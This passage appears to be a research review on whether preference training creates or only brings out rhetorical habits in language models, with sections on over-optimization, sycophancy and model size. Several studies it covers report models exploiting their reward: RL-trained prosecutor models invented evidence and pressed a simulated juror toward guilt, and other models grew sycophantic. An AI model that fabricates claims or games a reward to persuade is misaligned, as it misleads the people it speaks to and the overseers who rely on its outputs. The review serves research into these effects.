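Each test can mislead. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so a habit it "can't produce" is in practice one it produces too rarely to find. If a habit appears in one answer in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If they find none, they can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

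Examples in a prompt can teach a base model a new habit as well as reveal one it learned in pretraining. A base model that gets three answers ending in the same made-up word will probably end the fourth with it too. A good experiment would therefore include an invented habit as a control. If the model copies the invented habit as easily as a persuasive style, its ability to copy the persuasive style is poor evidence that the style came from pretraining.

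Steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, can fail because the researchers chose the wrong vector or because the base model doesn't answer questions.

### Why a large increase can still be elicitation

The reweighting formula multiplies the odds of behaviors the starting model already shows, and small multipliers for individual stylistic features compound when an answer has many of them.

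Suppose a starting model makes ten independent choices in each answer, such as whether to hedge and whether to open with a firm claim. For each choice, it picks the more persuasive option 10% of the time, so one answer in 10 billion has all ten persuasive options. Suppose also that raters prefer an answer with one extra persuasive option 61% of the time. With DPO's β set to 0.1, the ideal trained model picks each persuasive option about 90% of the time, and more than a third of its answers have all ten.

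PPO can produce answers that combine several rhetorical habits in a way nobody would find by sampling the starting model, even though that model already had each habit. It can build up these combinations gradually because it keeps sampling from the updated model. Once the first few habits are common, answers that combine them with rarer ones start to appear and can earn reward.

The size of an increase therefore can't show whether preference training created a habit or brought out one that was already there. Training could raise a habit's frequency from 10% to 90% just by bringing out what the model learned in pretraining, while a habit that rises from zero to only 5% could be new.

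### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version of the elicitation view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models learn their knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and alignment (here, instruction tuning and preference training) teaches them "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

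If that is right, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMa 65B on 1,000 prompts with answers, without any preference training, and called the result LIMA. They took 750 of the examples from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. They wrote most of the rest themselves, in the uniform tone of an AI assistant.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chat models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, the RLHF model in the earlier hedging comparison, and 43% of the time against GPT-4. So a model doesn't need preference training to write in a style that people like.

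However, people's preferences had shaped LIMA's training data. Zhou and colleagues took only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10, and they dropped any shorter than 1,200 characters. A model that imitates long, popular answers could pick up some of the habits that preference training rewards.

The small number of examples also doesn't prove that the habits were already there, since several passes over 1,000 examples might be enough to teach a new style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that such studies show that superficial methods can align a model to some degree, but don't establish how superficial alignment is.

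The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that some supporters of the hypothesis rely on evidence that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, others on evidence that changing a few parameters is enough, and others on evidence that a good prompt is enough. The paper proposes a stricter definition using algorithmic information theory, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

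In persuasion, "format" and "capability" overlap. Dropping a hedge changes the format, but finding the fact that will change a particular reader's mind looks more like a capability, so evidence about format may not apply to it.

### Which words change after training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis more directly by comparing base and chat models' predictions token by token. They had a chat model answer a question. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

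Llama 2 7B ranked the token chosen by its chat version first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In the paper's example, both models predicted "Chihuahua" as the answer to a question about dogs, along with most of the same details about its size. The tokens that changed most were words such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "sorry" and "Remember", which set the tone or organize the answer. The models also differed most at the beginning of an answer.

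These results suggest that the base model already had most of what it needed to write the chat model's answers. But at every position, the base model was continuing the chat model's words, and after "Thank you for asking! The", the natural prediction is more text in the same style. The test shows that a base model can continue a chat style once something else has started it.

Changing a few tokens can also greatly affect how persuasive an answer is. In a 200-token answer, a 5–8% change is 10 to 16 tokens, enough to remove every "perhaps". But Lin and colleagues did not count hedges and boosters separately, and some of the changed words they list belong to refusals and safety warnings, which hardly make an answer more persuasive.

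A base model and a chat model can also rank the same token first while giving it very different probabilities. The base model might give it 40% and the chat model 99%. Even if the base model gave every token in a 200-token answer a probability of 90%, it would write that exact answer less than once in a billion attempts.

### Giving a base model a few examples

Lin and colleagues also tried to get chat-style answers from base models without further training. Their prompt, URIAL, contained a description of a helpful and honest assistant and three questions with answers. They wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with an engaging restatement of the question, a numbered list where suitable, and a friendly summary.

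GPT-4 rated the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and engagement, while ChatGPT rated safety. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, including a prompt whose example answers were correct but plain.

| Model and prompt | Average rating | Engagement | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 2.90 | 3.09 | 162 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.18 | 3.23 | 87 |
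| Base model, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.65 | 200 |
| Chat model | 4.47 | 4.70 | 247 |

Plain examples barely helped, while URIAL closed most of the gap to the chat model. The larger Llama 2 70B base model scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.62 with only one example, compared with 4.67 for the chat version. The base models could clearly produce a style that GPT-4 rates highly, which is good evidence that preference training brings out habits learned in pretraining.

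The experiment doesn't show where the style came from, though. The example answers imitated preference-trained chat models, so the base model could have copied the style from the examples. Examples in an invented style would have been a useful control. The ratings also came from the same kind of model that the examples imitated, and none measured whether an answer convinced anyone.

Example answers may not bring out every habit fully. In the test by Lake and colleagues, they made Llama 2 7B's answers much longer, but still only about half as long as its chat version's. Better examples might have closed the gap, or post-training may have taught the model to write at greater length than examples can easily elicit.

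### Steering base models towards analogies

Xu looked inside seven base models and their chat versions for one rhetorical habit, explaining by analogy. The models read prompts asking for a technical explanation of some concept and prompts asking for an analogy. For each layer of a model, Xu averaged the activations at the end of each kind of prompt and subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \mu_{\text{analogy}} - \mu_{\text{literal}}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

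Here $x$ is the model's activation at that layer as it writes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added vector $v$. If $v$ represents the habit, adding it should produce analogies even when the prompt asks for a technical explanation. This happened in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, while random vectors of the same size had no effect.

The scores below combine ratings of analogy quality, fluency and relevance to the question, each from 1 to 5. The last two columns give the cosine similarity between the base model's vector and the chat model's, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

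| Family | Steered base models | Steered chat models | Highest similarity, any two layers | Similarity at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 1.36–1.88 | 3.52–3.90 | 0.37–0.66 | 0.31–0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 2.57–3.05 | 3.14–3.23 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.17–0.46 |

Xu concludes that the direction for analogies exists in every base model, but steering works only to the extent that the model was trained on instruction data. This would explain why the model families ranked as they did, since Qwen's pretraining included such data and Gemma's did not.

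The evidence for this appealing account is weaker than it looks. Subtracting a model's average activations on two different sets of prompts nearly always gives some vector. One set contained explicit requests for an analogy, so a base model's vector might represent the wording of those requests rather than the writing of analogies.

The low scores of the Gemma base models are also hard to interpret. The models scored only about 1.2 for relevance because they didn't answer the questions. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which a single low rating pulls down sharply, so even with perfect ratings for their analogies and prose, the models would have scored only 2.4 overall. Xu acknowledges that a failure to steer these models can't be fully separated from their general inability to follow instructions.

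The similarity figures don't clearly support the account either. Qwen's 0.94 to 0.97 is the highest value among all pairs of layers, of which the largest model has 4,096. At the same layer, Qwen's similarity is no higher than Gemma's. Llama has the lowest similarity, although its base model responded to steering better than Gemma's did.

Xu's measure of how much steering changes a model's predictions is also ambiguous. Xu interprets a small change in the Gemma base models as a sign that the vector had no connection to their output, but interprets an even smaller change in the chat version of Qwen 2.5 32B as a sign that the connection already existed.

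The results suggest that post-training can make a rhetorical habit easier to trigger, but they cover only one habit. Xu leaves open whether hedging works the same way. Xu also attributes the change to instruction tuning, although the released chat models can include preference training, as Meta's do.

### Comparing models with human writing

If post-training changes a model's style, the base model should write more like the people whose text it learned from than the post-trained model does. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* tested this by giving models the first 500 words of a human text and comparing their continuations with the human's. It compared them on six dimensions of style that the linguist Douglas Biber derived in 1988 from grammatical features that tend to occur together. One dimension runs from neutral exposition to overt persuasion.

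Human style also drifts within a text, so the researchers divided each model's shift by a measure of that drift:

$$b_d = \frac{\text{average difference between the human and model continuations}}{\text{standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human text}}$$

The subscript $d$ is the dimension, and a value near zero means the model kept to the human style. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human writing overall, with shifts about as large as those between the two halves of a human text. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 was also close to human writing, although it shifted significantly on three dimensions, including the one for persuasion. Most chat models moved further from human style, often in the same directions.

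Some of that difference came from the prompts. The base models got only the text, while the chat models were also told to continue it in the same style for at least 5,000 words. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used, its style changed so much that its output resembled that of newer OpenAI models more than its own output without that prompt. A prompt can therefore change a model's style a lot without any further training.

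GPT-3.5 Turbo also imitated human texts very well when the researchers had it complete text instead of chat, at least with ordinary random sampling. It had been through RLHF, so this training hadn't erased the human styles learned in pretraining. The chat style may partly be a default that the chat format triggers, which fits the idea that preference training brings out existing habits better than the idea that it replaces them.

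Reinhart and colleagues' *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (2025) counted individual features in a similar test of GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and several Llama models. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "she left, slamming the door", 2 to 5 times as often as people, and nominalizations, such as "improvement" in place of "improve", 1.5 to 2 times as often. The GPT-4o models used words such as "palpable" and "camaraderie" more than 100 times as often as people. The Llama base models imitated human text better.

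*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested also used both constructions more than people do, and that they used longer words.

All of these features occur in ordinary English, so elicitation can explain the increases. With the DPO setting from the earlier example, a 61% preference for answers containing a word is enough to raise the odds of using it a hundredfold. But we don't know whether raters liked "palpable", or which training stage made it common.

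Feature counts can also mislead when one model writes longer or more complex replies. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions in everyday dialogues. The tuned models had 56% higher odds of reusing a given grammatical pattern from the previous turn. But their replies contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match a pattern. For replies with the same amount of structure, their odds were about 40% lower. Counts of rhetorical devices have the same problem, because a longer answer has more room for every device.

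### A habit that post-training removed

Post-training doesn't always amplify a base model's habits. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how often models use em dashes and markdown, the code for headings, bullet points and bold text. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 4 em dashes and 28 pieces of markdown across ten essays. The Instruct version's essays were slightly longer overall but had no em dashes and 5 pieces of markdown.

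The drop is probably real, even though the base model used only four em dashes. At that rate, the Instruct model would have used between four and five on average, and the chance of its using none would be about 1% if each dash were independent. The Instruct versions of two Llama models also used no em dashes in about 40,000 words of other essays.

Models from other developers use far more em dashes. GPT-4.1 averaged 10.6 per 1,000 words and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.1, compared with 3.2 in a sample of human essays. Even when told not to use them, GPT-4.1 used 3.9. Freeburg argues that pretraining on markdown gives all models a tendency to use dashes as structural markers, and that each developer's RLHF then strengthens or weakens that tendency.

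The reweighting formula allows training to suppress a habit as well as amplify it, since it lowers the odds of whatever the reward penalizes. But Freeburg had no base models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the claim that these companies' training amplified the em dash habit is a guess. The base Llama model also used em dashes much less often than the human essays did, which doesn't suggest a strong tendency from pretraining. And because the Instruct model had also been through instruction tuning, that step, rather than RLHF, may have removed its em dashes.

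### Reinforcement learning with known pretraining data

Researchers studying elicitation usually have to guess what the base model learned, because developers rarely publish all of their pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this by pretraining small models from scratch on open data. They included up to three sets of solved maths problems with recognizable formats. Two sets gave the solutions in different styles of computer code, and the third explained them in words. They then trained the models directly with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

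The models quickly settled on one of the formats they had learned in pretraining and mostly stopped using the others. It wasn't always the format they had used most. One model with 150 million parameters at first wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in the other, TinyGSM, but soon wrote almost entirely in TinyGSM. A model with 1 billion parameters ended up explaining its solutions in words, which had been its rarest format.

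These are large changes in style, and we know that every format came from pretraining. Zhao and colleagues also ran a version of the sampling test, measuring how often a single attempt was right and how often at least one of 64 attempts was right. In the main run, the single-attempt rate rose but the 64-attempt rate fell slightly. If training had taught the model to solve new kinds of problem, the 64-attempt rate should have risen too. Training had instead made the model more likely to give answers it could already find.

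The reward depended only on correct answers, but training changed other habits too. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model only on TinyGSM, reinforcement learning made it settle on one kind of quotation mark around its comments. This choice doesn't affect a program's answer, so the habit presumably spread because it happened to appear in programs that earned reward. A rhetorical habit could spread the same way, even if raters never noticed it.

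Training can also lead to a worse format. In another run, the pretraining data contained twice as many copies of TinyGSM's rival. The model converged on the rival, although the model's TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate before training, and its final accuracy was lower than in the first run. This is another departure from the ideal reweighting formula, which should have favoured the more accurate format.

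Zhao and colleagues didn't use human preferences, and their models are tiny by current standards. Their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can work mainly by amplifying pretraining patterns, but not how much of a chatbot's persuasive style comes from this.

### Separating preference training from instruction tuning

Of the studies above that compare base and chat style, Lin and colleagues' comes closest to showing what preference training adds to instruction tuning. They examined Llama 2 Chat, which had RLHF, and two instruction-tuned models, Vicuna 7B (built on the same base model) and a version of Mistral 7B. In all three, only a small share of tokens fell outside the base model's three most likely choices, and the words that changed were similar across the models.

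This suggests that instruction tuning alone can produce most of the recognizable chat style. But Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so it was imitating a preference-optimized model.

The earlier comparisons of GPT-3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference training, and both found that preference training added certainty beyond what instruction tuning had produced. They measured how often a habit appeared at each stage, but didn't check whether an earlier checkpoint could have produced it with enough samples or a good prompt.

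Best-of-N is a cleaner test of elicitation because it only selects among answers the model has already written. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, letting a reward model choose among Llama's replies made the chatbot more persuasive. The chat model could already write the more persuasive replies without learning anything new.

Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots show a similar pattern with actual training. Before RLHF, the chatbots sometimes claimed that a product had a feature it lacked, and RLHF made such claims much more common. Both results show that the starting model had the habit, but not whether the habit came from pretraining, because both starting models had already been trained further after pretraining.

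Researchers could also use best-of-N to test for new learning, by picking the most persuasive of 1,000 answers to each prompt from the starting model and checking whether they convince as many readers as ordinary answers from the preference-optimized model. If they do, elicitation could explain the change. If the preference-optimized model's answers convince more readers, training either taught it something new or combined habits that appear together too rarely to show up in 1,000 samples. Repeating the test with the base model, and with example answers in the prompt, would help show how much of the style was available before instruction tuning.

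## How does the effect change with stronger optimization and larger models?

Stronger optimization usually makes a rewarded style more common, but if it goes far enough, it also produces answers that raters like less. The effect of model size is less clear. Larger models write somewhat more persuasive texts, but we can't tell from this whether preference training changes their style more than that of small models.

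### Approval rises, then falls

A reward model only approximates what raters prefer. If a language model trains against it for long enough, its scores can keep rising while people like its answers less and less. This is called reward over-optimization. Measuring it is expensive because people have to rate answers at every level of optimization.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost by using a reward model in place of the raters. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT study as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used up to 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized instruction-tuned GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-N.

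As optimization got stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The researchers measured strength by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N and equals $\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$. These formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

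The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. $a$ controls how fast approval rises initially, and $b$ controls how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$.

Here is the best-of-N formula with invented constants, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$:

| N | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
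|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

In this example, best-of-4 gives more than half of the largest possible gain, and the gain declines slowly after its peak. The general shape is well supported, because Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to N = 60,000.

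PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so the same KL doesn't mean the same optimization strength for both methods. Adding a KL penalty to PPO didn't improve the gold score at a given KL. It had the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### Two kinds of reward error

Some of a reward model's errors are random. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both have an average of zero, and both follow a bell curve. An answer with proxy score $s$ then has an expected gold score of

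$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold score, only half of any apparent improvement is real. But the gold score would still rise, so this noise can't explain why it eventually falls.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. They also mention seeing optimized models in other experiments write very long answers when a short one would have been preferable.

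Developers can reduce this problem by collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model during training. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting PPO training into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. In the new ratings, raters would mark down answers that had become too long for their taste, but not confident errors that they believed themselves.

### Style can change before approval peaks

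The gold score predicts whether people will approve of an answer, not whether it is true. If raters like confident wrong answers, a language model that learns to write them will therefore appear to have improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover cases where labelers choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

The false positive rate could therefore rise while the gold score is still rising. Correctness can also peak before approval, as in the maths experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

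A large change in style also requires surprisingly little divergence. In the earlier example, training raised the share of assertive answers from 30% to 90%. If nothing else about the answers changes, the KL divergence is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.79$$

This about equals the divergence of best-of-5. Doubling the average answer from 80 to 160 tokens, as in the DPO example, takes a divergence of only 0.31. In the table above, approval peaks at a divergence of about 6, so a model could become much more assertive and long-winded well before over-optimization lowers its ratings.

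Real training changes many things at once, so these figures are the minimum divergence needed for such a shift. Gao and colleagues didn't measure hedging or persuasion, so their curves can't show when either changes.

### The same curve in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can also overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using three training methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven levels of optimization strength. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

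With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as divergence increased. Runs with weak KL penalties had their highest win rates after only a quarter of the training data. The PPO formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N formula. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes this rise and fall as common in methods of this type. Its version of DPO, which adjusts the KL penalty, reached a higher peak than ordinary DPO.

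Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline by showing that the stored comparisons determine little about the trained model's probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely at the start. One rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probabilities, whether they have 50% each or almost nothing each, with the rest going to C, which nobody rated. Training can therefore move a model towards answers, and presumably styles, that no rater approved.

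Developers may not notice this from the usual training statistics, because for DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model ranked the stored pairs had little or no relation to its win rate.

Length was the only stylistic feature the researchers examined. They measured how much of the variation in DPO's implicit reward on new prompts was explained by length. Length explained more in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, and more in runs that stayed close to the starting model. They suggest that a model relies on simple features such as length when it has limited capacity or must stay close to its starting point. This fits the calculation above, in which doubling the length required very little divergence.

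The evidence has the same weakness as Park and colleagues' length regression, because the implicit reward tends to grow with length anyway. It also doesn't show how much longer the answers became. A length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the hump, so length can't be the only thing DPO over-optimizes.

### A hundred steps of training to persuade

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* measured persuasion itself as training progressed. The researchers used 1,221 historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and kept 100 for testing. A language model playing the prosecutor received a list of the evidence and tried over three rounds to convince a juror, played by the larger model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that the defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus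 for correct formatting.

The stubborn version of the juror started at a 10% probability of guilt. These are the results before and after 100 steps of reinforcement learning:

| | Before training | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift, Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Belief shift, Qwen3-8B | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Fabricated claims per game | about 1 | more than 6 |

Both trained prosecutors ended at an average shift of 0.86 out of a possible 0.9, leaving the juror about 96% sure of guilt. Neither model had much room left to improve, so their equal results don't show that size makes no difference.

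In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4-billion-parameter model told the juror about a handwritten note and "A public-house surveillance video", neither of which was in the evidence. The trials in the dataset end in 1913, before surveillance video existed. The model also told the juror that the evidence raised the probability of guilt to over 90%. The researchers call this tactic "belief coercion", and it became much more common during training. It is an extreme form of assertiveness because the model tells the juror what to conclude.

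The researchers had told the simulated juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, whereas a human juror might have questioned the video. This made inventing evidence unusually effective. In 8,800 games with various prompts, fabrication, misrepresentation and belief coercion were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger belief shifts. Some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts, so honest persuasion could earn reward too.

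More training also made the models worse at recognizing false claims. The researchers collected fabricated claims from checkpoints at steps 0, 50 and 100 and asked each checkpoint whether they were true. Later checkpoints accepted more of these claims, even when asked outside the trial. However, the claims that later checkpoints invented were easier to recognize as false. Some of the fabrication may therefore have come from confusion about the evidence, as well as a tendency to say whatever persuaded the juror.

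The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misleading or coercive tactic. After 200 steps, the models used less than half as many of these tactics, but the belief shifts they produced had improved by only 26–27%. Without the penalty, the improvement was 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The prompts differed, so the comparison is inexact, but the models seem to have relied on these tactics for much of their extra persuasiveness.

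The model that played the juror also counted the fabricated claims. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, but none of those games came from models trained for persuasion alone, which fabricated the most. The increase in fabrication is probably real because it is so large.

This is good evidence that stronger optimization for persuasion can increase both persuasion and false claims. It doesn't show that training for ordinary approval would do the same, because the reward was the juror's change of mind, not whether anyone liked the argument. Both prosecutors were also post-trained chat models before the experiment began.

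### The trained model and the reward model

Gao and colleagues separately varied the sizes of the trained model and the reward model used in RLHF. With the trained model fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, larger reward models led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* builds on this by examining how far a given amount of preference data justifies moving from the starting model.

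The size of the trained model mattered less. Gao and colleagues fixed the reward model and compared trained models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization because it started with better answers, but the gold scores of both models peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This result is preliminary because they compared only two sizes.

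Model size mattered more in the DPO experiments. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones and started getting worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization.

The two results may be compatible, because a DPO model also serves as its own reward model. Making it larger enlarges both the policy and the reward model, so the benefit that Rafailov and colleagues found could come from learning the preferences better, as it did with larger reward models in the earlier experiment.

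A better reward model won't necessarily make answers less rhetorical, though. Making the reward model larger, like training it on more data, can't remove a bias that raters share, and may help it learn that bias more accurately.

### Sycophancy across sizes and training steps

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) measured sycophancy in models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters after 0, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 steps of RLHF. This is one of the few studies that follow RLHF from a true base model, at step 0.

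Each question began with a short biography of the user. In one question, a PhD student at MIT says that private companies have too much influence on language research, then asks whether the model agrees. Larger models gave the user's preferred answer more often. The largest did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and the base models were about as sycophantic as the RLHF-trained ones.

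This suggests that the sycophancy came from pretraining and that RLHF did not remove it. But the test could have missed an increase. An answer counted as sycophantic if the user's choice had the highest probability, so a rise in that probability from 55% to 95% would not have changed the result. The largest models were also close to the maximum at step 0.

The pattern doesn't hold for every large base model either. OpenAI's davinci, with 175 billion parameters, chose the user's answer only slightly more often than chance on the same questions about language research. Anthropic's pretraining data or prompts may therefore have mattered as well as size.

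Perez and colleagues trained each model against a preference model of the same size, so their RLHF results can't separate the effect of the language model's size from that of the preference model's size. The base models had not been trained against a preference model, so the rise in sycophancy with size among them must come from the language models themselves.

Other behaviours did change with more RLHF. Models usually moved steadily towards the answers of the fully trained version, which expressed stronger political views and more often endorsed statements about wanting to persuade people. Neither endorsing such statements nor being sycophantic makes a model persuasive, so the study is more useful as a warning that the same training can affect different behaviours very differently than as evidence about persuasion.

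### Larger models and political messages

Hackenburg and colleagues (2024) measured how model size affects persuasion. They had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested the messages in an experiment with 25,982 people. Each participant read a message by a model, a message by a person, or nothing, and then gave their opinion. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers fine-tuned the open base models on the same instruction data, but the commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had their developers' own training.

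A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. The effect grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters:

$$\text{opinion change} \approx 5.77 + 1.26\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{parameters}}{37.9\text{ billion}}\right)$$

Doubling a model's size therefore added about 0.9 points, and making it ten times larger added about 2.9. At that rate, going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds about 2.9 points, and gaining another 2.9 would take a model with 700 billion. The researchers call these sharply diminishing returns. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, although both were probably far larger.

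Much of the benefit of size seems to have come from larger models doing the task properly. The researchers scored messages on whether they were readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. When they adjusted for this score, size no longer had a significant effect. The commercial models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected little further improvement from size alone.

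This explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and larger models nearly always did the task better, which makes it hard to separate the effect of model size from that of task performance. Message length didn't reliably predict persuasion, but the messages were all about 150 to 250 words long, so the study provides little evidence about much longer answers.

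The expected ceiling also applied only to single messages. In the later UK conversations, larger models with identical chat training were still more persuasive.

None of the models in the 2024 study was trained specifically for persuasion, so the study can't show how much preference training adds at each size. It does support the earlier caution about small models such as Wen and colleagues' reading model, which became more persuasive partly by becoming more coherent.
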